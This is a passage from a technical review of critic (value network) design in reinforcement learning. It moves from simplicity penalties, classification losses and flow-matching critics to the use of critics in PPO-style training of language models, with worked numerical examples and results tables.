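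Better evidence would come from changing simplicity directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, do this with a penalty during training. They draw a straight line between two inputs, compute the network's output at points along it, and fit a polynomial to the result. If $c_k$ is the coefficient of the component with degree $k$, the *effective degree* is

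$$\sum_k k\,|c_k|.$$

A coefficient of 1 at degree 1 and 0.2 at degree 5 gives an effective degree of 2. Zhang and colleagues averaged the effective degree over many lines and added it as a penalty to the loss of PPO's actor on four ProcGen games. On unseen levels, agents trained with the penalty reached higher scores in three games and learned faster in the fourth, based on averages over three runs.

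This is some evidence that simplicity helps a policy generalise. However, the penalty also falls when the output varies less overall, even if its shape stays the same, so the gain may not come from simplicity alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't penalise the critic, and Garbers had found no clear gain from penalising critic complexity, so for critics the link between simplicity and performance is still only a correlation.

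### Classification instead of regression

Value networks usually learn by regression, which minimises the squared difference between estimate and target. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, keep the targets but turn the problem into classification. The network outputs a probability $\hat p_i$ for each of $m$ evenly spaced values $z_i$, and the value estimate is their average:

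$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^m \hat p_i(s,a)\, z_i.$$

Training converts the target $y$ into probabilities $p_i$ over the same values and minimises the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log \hat p_i$.

Suppose the values are 1 apart and the target is 2.3. The simplest exact conversion, called *two-hot*, assigns a probability of 0.7 to 2 and 0.3 to 3. Farebrother and colleagues' preferred method, *HL-Gauss*, centres a bell curve on the target and gives each value the area under the curve in its bin:

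$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i + w/2 - y}{\tau}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i - w/2 - y}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $w$ is the width of a bin and $\tau$ is the spread of the curve. With their usual setting of $\tau = 0.75w$, the target of 2.3 becomes a probability of 0.13 at 1, 0.46 at 2, 0.34 at 3 and 0.05 at 4, with very small probabilities further out. The average is still about 2.3, but the probabilities now also reflect which values are close to each other.

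Farebrother and colleagues compared HL-Gauss with squared error in several existing systems.

| Task | Improvement with HL-Gauss |
|---|---|
| Single Atari games, mixture-of-experts network | 30% |
| Many Atari games with one network | 1.8 to 2.1 times the performance |
| Robotic manipulation, transformer | 67% |
| Chess without search, transformer | 70%, measured by the gap to the engine Stockfish |
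| Wordle, transformer | 40% |

Gradient size is one likely reason for the improvement. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to $Q - y$, so a target that is off by 100 has a hundred times the effect of one off by 1. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each output before normalisation is $\hat p_i - p_i$, which lies between −1 and 1. The estimate also can't leave the range of the $z_i$, so it can't diverge, though it can still be wrong.

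Farebrother and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better handling of noisy and changing targets. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chess network also improved, and it learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than its own changing estimates.

SimbaV2's loss is also a form of classification, though it predicts the distribution of returns. Replacing it with squared error lowered the average score from 0.892 to 0.846, with most of the drop in two of the five groups of tasks. Removing the reward scaling, which also steadies the gradients, lowered the score by about as much, to 0.852. Lee and colleagues ran each of these variants only three times, and the confidence intervals overlap with the full version's.

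### Critics that compute a value in steps

An ordinary critic computes its value estimate in a single pass through the network. *floq* (Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses *flow matching*, a technique from image generation that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. Its critic starts from a random number $z_0$ and turns it into the value estimate over $K$ steps. At each step, the network takes the state, the action, the current number and the time $t$, which runs from 0 to 1, and outputs a velocity $v$. The critic then adds $v/K$ to the number.

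To train the network, they choose a random point on the straight path from $z_0$ to the usual bootstrapped target $y$ and minimise

$$\big(v(t, z_t) - (y - z_0)\big)^2, \qquad z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,y.$$

If $z_0$ is 2 and the target is 10, the right velocity is 8 everywhere on the path, and four steps go through 4, 6 and 8 to 10. If an error in the first step gives 3 instead of 4, the number at $t = 0.25$ is on the path from a different starting point, about 0.67, which training has also covered. The right velocity from there is $(10 - 3)/(1 - 0.25) \approx 9.3$, so the remaining three steps still reach 10. Later steps can correct a calculation error like this one, but not an error in the target.

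The first version of the flow critic made little use of the current number, so it behaved like an ordinary critic and performed no better. Agrawalla and colleagues fixed this by widening the range of starting numbers and changing how they encoded the current number and the time. The flow critic then performed nearly 1.8 times as well as ordinary critics on a set of difficult robot tasks with fixed datasets. It also beat larger ordinary critics and residual networks that used the same computation.

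Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, tested whether flow critics owe their advantage to learning the whole distribution of returns, as other flow critics do. When they changed their own critic to learn the distribution, success rates fell from 52 to 30 per cent on one maze task and from 86 to 74 per cent on another, and stayed the same on two further tasks. Learning the distribution therefore isn't necessary for the advantage.

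Agrawalla and colleagues propose two other causes. One is recovery from early errors, as in the example above. They tested it by computing the first quarter of the steps with outdated weights. Success rose from 45 to 50 per cent on one task and from 72 to 84 on another, but fell from 98 to 43 on a third, so recovery doesn't work on every task. When they added noise to the training targets, flow critics also lost less performance than ordinary ones.

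The other proposed cause is that the features adapt better to new targets. Partway through training, Agrawalla and colleagues froze all but the last two layers. Ordinary critics, including residual networks and transformers, then failed almost completely on nearly every task. Flow critics recovered to about the level of flow critics without frozen layers on all but one task. A flow critic trained with a single step did better than ordinary critics but worse than the full method. The advantage over ordinary critics disappeared when the network predicted the target instead of the velocity at each step.

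Agrawalla and colleagues also prove, for linear models, that a flow critic can follow a changing target without changing its features, by adjusting how much each step contributes. An ordinary linear critic can't do this. However, the flow critic in the proof has separate weights for these contributions and the ordinary critic doesn't, so the proof doesn't show that trained flow critics work this way. The freezing experiments are stronger evidence that they do.

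If their features adapt better, flow critics should also cope well with many updates per unit of experience. At high update-to-data ratios, with earlier data already in the replay buffer, agents with flow critics reached about twice the final return of agents with ordinary critics and needed about a fifth as much experience.

### What larger networks fix

In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents with up to 362 million parameters. These agents have an actor, a critic, and an encoder that turns observations into features and learns by predicting rewards and future states. Ma and colleagues enlarged each part separately, up to five times in both width and depth, on two of the hardest simulated-robot tasks.

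With layer normalisation and residual connections, the encoder kept improving as it grew, but a critic with the same components did not. Large critics without residual connections collapsed. The most reliable remedy was to keep only 40 per cent of the critic's connections and regularly replace the weakest ones during training. Actors did best when the same connections stayed missing throughout training, because replacing connections made their training unstable. At full size, the original agent failed completely. Adding residual connections prevented the collapse, and removing connections in the critic and actor improved performance substantially further.

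The contrast between encoder and critic suggests that large critics are hard to train because of TD training rather than their size. Ma and colleagues also point to contrastive critics, which learn without TD targets and scale much better. But the encoder and critic differ in their inputs and outputs as well as their training signals, so comparing them isn't a controlled test.

A larger critic can produce better targets and make use of larger batches, provided the architecture keeps training stable. But large dense critics lose more plasticity, and policy churn increases with size. Extra parameters also provide no information about the value of untried actions, and they barely reduced the errors from long chains of bootstrapping in Park and colleagues' combination-lock tasks.

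## Value networks in the training of language models

Critics for language models can have billions of parameters, far more than the networks in those experiments. Yet *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that methods without a critic have become the default in this field. A full-size critic roughly doubles the memory needed for training, and its estimates are often poor.

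A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is an action that extends it. On a maths problem the reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward and no discounting, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. The critic is usually a second copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of a next token.

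Since the next state is certain and the reward before the end is zero, the advantage of a step is the difference between two values:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of solving a problem. Its first step raises the chance to 90 per cent, its second contains a mistake that lowers it to 20 per cent, and its final answer is wrong. The advantages are 0.5, −0.7 and −0.2, so training encourages the first step even though the answer was wrong. If the critic estimates the value after the first step as 0.3 instead of 0.9, that step's advantage becomes −0.1 and training discourages it.

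In practice, PPO adds up the differences over later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per token. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline. Its errors can bias the update only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

### Checking a critic by repeated sampling

Researchers can easily return a language model to an earlier state by feeding the partial text back in. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used this to check PPO's critic. It sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step and took their average reward as the true value, with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

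When DeepSeekMath 7B was trained on competition problems, the critic often gave high values to hopeless states and low values to promising ones. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the true value started low and reached only 65 per cent. When Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from one point, the critic picked the best about as often as chance for most of training. Its errors were also larger at later reasoning steps. They suspect that the critic memorised the early steps, which resemble its training data, and failed to generalise to the more varied later ones.

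They rule out insufficient training because the critic's *explained variance* was between 0.7 and 0.9. This is the share of the variation in returns $G$ that the estimates $\hat V$ account for:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

But a critic can have a high explained variance even if its estimates carry no information about individual steps. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent of the time. A critic that distinguishes only the two types of problem, and outputs 0.95 or 0.05 throughout each attempt, has an explained variance of 0.81. The difference between its successive estimates is zero at every step before the last.

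VinePPO replaces the critic's value estimates with the average reward of nine new continuations sampled from each step. When the true value is 0.5, such an estimate is typically off by 0.17. These errors are random and average out over many updates, whereas a value network can repeat the same error on similar text.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both datasets. With the 7B model, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the gradient steps and two thirds of the wall-clock time, even though sampling made each iteration up to twice as slow. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO also did better than PPO on test problems. Unlike standard PPO, VinePPO gives all tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage, so more accurate value estimates may not explain the whole improvement.

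### What group-based methods lose

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, every token in those two gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in the other six gets −0.58. The group's average reward estimates the prompt's value directly, so no value network has to generalise from other problems.

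However, GRPO has no value estimate for any later state, so in the earlier example it would penalise the good first step as much as the mistake that followed. Good steps occur more often in correct answers, so with enough samples GRPO still reinforces them on balance, but the model learns less from each answer. It learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward.

### Value pre-training and long answers

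Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that PPO fails on long reasoning because of how its critic is trained. In their experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, standard PPO quickly made the answers shorter and less accurate. They identified two causes.

The critic has commonly been initialised from a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. This model gives low scores to unfinished text, so its estimates rise along an answer even when the true value stays the same. Early tokens get credit for this rise, and the policy learns to write shorter answers.

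The other cause was using $\lambda = 0.95$ in the critic's training targets. The final reward then has a weight of only 0.6 per cent in the target for a token 100 tokens earlier, so the critic learns the values of early tokens almost entirely from its own estimates.

VC-PPO first trains the critic on complete returns while the policy stays fixed, a step called *value pre-training*. The critic continues to learn from complete returns afterwards, while the actor keeps a $\lambda$ below 1. On problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, VC-PPO scored 41.9 per cent, GRPO 35.8 and standard PPO 5.6. When longer answers were allowed, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. More pre-training wasn't always better. After 100 steps of policy training, the score was 30.1 with a critic pre-trained for 100 steps and 25.1 with one pre-trained for 150, possibly because the critic with more pre-training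 had overfitted.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also adjusted the actor's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each answer, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$. This makes $\lambda$ 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer, so the final reward keeps some influence on early tokens. The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
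| DAPO, an improved GRPO without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pre-training | 11 |
| VAPO with the same $\lambda$ for actor and critic | 33 |
| VAPO without the length adjustment | 45 |

The critic may not account for all of VAPO's lead over DAPO. VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and it scored 54 without this step. The drop to 11 is more informative, since it means a badly initialised critic can be much worse than none.

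### Why critics remain inaccurate

Value pre-training prevents the collapse, but it doesn't make critics good at judging steps. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, repeated the test with 256 continuations on newer models whose critics had value pre-training. PPO's critic again became less accurate as the answer went on, and its mean squared error reached about 0.15, a typical error of almost 0.4. By the end of an answer, it distinguished successful attempts from failed ones 78 per cent of the time. But credit assignment depends on the changes in the critic's estimates, and for the two most common kinds of reasoning step, these had almost no correlation with the true changes.

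Liang and colleagues think the critic lacks information. Their method gives it other attempts at the same problem, usually one correct and one incorrect, labelled as such. The policy does not receive these attempts. This cut the final error to 0.05 and raised the correlation to about 0.2. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.3 on five sets of maths problems, compared with 43.5 with PPO and 46.2 with DAPO. Without the labels, the average was 44.1, so the critic needs them.

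A different explanation is that an ordinary critic can't do enough computation in a single pass. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed model. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between random seeds at every size. Shan and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what such networks can represent, similar to the one Feng and Zhong proved. The variation between seeds suggests that training is also a problem, because a network that does better with another seed hasn't reached the limit of its capacity.

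The alternative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It was more accurate than an ordinary critic at every size, and it improved as it grew. Given eight possible continuations, it picked the best one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary critic and 12.5 per cent for chance. The next table shows the mean squared error of both critics on familiar and unfamiliar types of problem.

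| Problems | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training problems | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| MATH-500, easier | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024, harder | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA, general science | 0.058 | 0.030 |

The errors in different rows aren't directly comparable, because values are easy to predict on problems that the model nearly always fails. But within each row, the reasoning critic's relative advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems. A critic must also generalise in this way during training, because the policy's answers gradually move away from those the critic first learned from.

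The reasoning critic improved the policy modestly, with an average score of 51.9 on six sets of maths problems, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO and 50.2 for GRPO. Each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as with standard PPO. General ability isn't enough to estimate the value of a partial answer accurately. GPT-5, without special training, had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. The value depends on which model will finish the answer, and GPT-5 had little information about that model.

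Smaller critics can also work. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved an 8-billion-parameter actor, though less than a full-size critic did. When Liang and colleagues gave such a small critic the labelled attempts, it explained 0.66 of the variance in returns, compared with 0.45 for PPO's full-size 4-billion-parameter critic. The policy scored 47.8, still above DAPO. For language models, the critic's input seems to matter more than its size.

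A critic may also make the policy generalise worse, as Raileanu and Fergus argued for video games. In an experiment with robot models that follow written instructions, *WCM* (2026) reports that fixing all value estimates at zero improved performance in unfamiliar conditions when performance in familiar conditions was equal.

### When a critic is worth its cost

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, derive a test for whether a critic is better than a constant baseline. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's errors, $P_B$ the variance of the true values across states, and $R$ the variance due to random continuations. If the critic's errors are independent of that randomness,

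$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}.$$

A critic therefore reduces the variance of the advantages only if its explained variance is positive. Pan and colleagues calculate explained variance separately for each prompt, so a critic that predicts only how hard a problem is scores zero. Their method uses the critic when the score is positive and the group's average reward otherwise. On the puzzle game Sokoban, it solved 60 per cent of test cases, compared with 31 per cent for PPO and 16 per cent for GRPO. On maths problems, it solved 42 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for PPO and 38 per cent for GRPO.

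Critics have a practical advantage when each prompt gets only one attempt, or when tasks are so long that waiting for a group of attempts is slow. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained on single attempts with an extensively pre-trained critic, which they updated twice for every policy update. On the BeyondAIME problems, their 30-billion-parameter model scored 74.8, compared with 70.8 for GRPO with the same safeguards against outdated data. Replacing the critic with an average of recent rewards for each prompt lowered the score to 55.3. The method also helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. However, a critic isn't strictly necessary for training on single attempts, since *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes long training runs without one.

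The broadest comparison comes from Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They measure how closely an update follows the true policy gradient by the cosine of the angle between them. For a batch of $B$ attempts, its expected value is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $\nu$ is the noise in a single attempt and $c$ is the cosine with unlimited data. Suppose a method with a critic has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and a group-based method has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts, the cosines are 0.57 and 0.29, so the critic helps. With 10,000, they are 0.80 and 0.91. A larger batch averages out noise, but it can't remove the bias from a critic that generalises badly.

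PPO's advantage over GRPO disappeared as batches grew. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 attempts. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic's estimates and drew level with the others. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computation.

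These figures may overstate how well a critic would do if it saw only the text so far, because Wei and colleagues gave theirs extra information, such as a reference solution or the tests that grade a task. They also ran each terminal experiment only once and did not vary the size of the critic.
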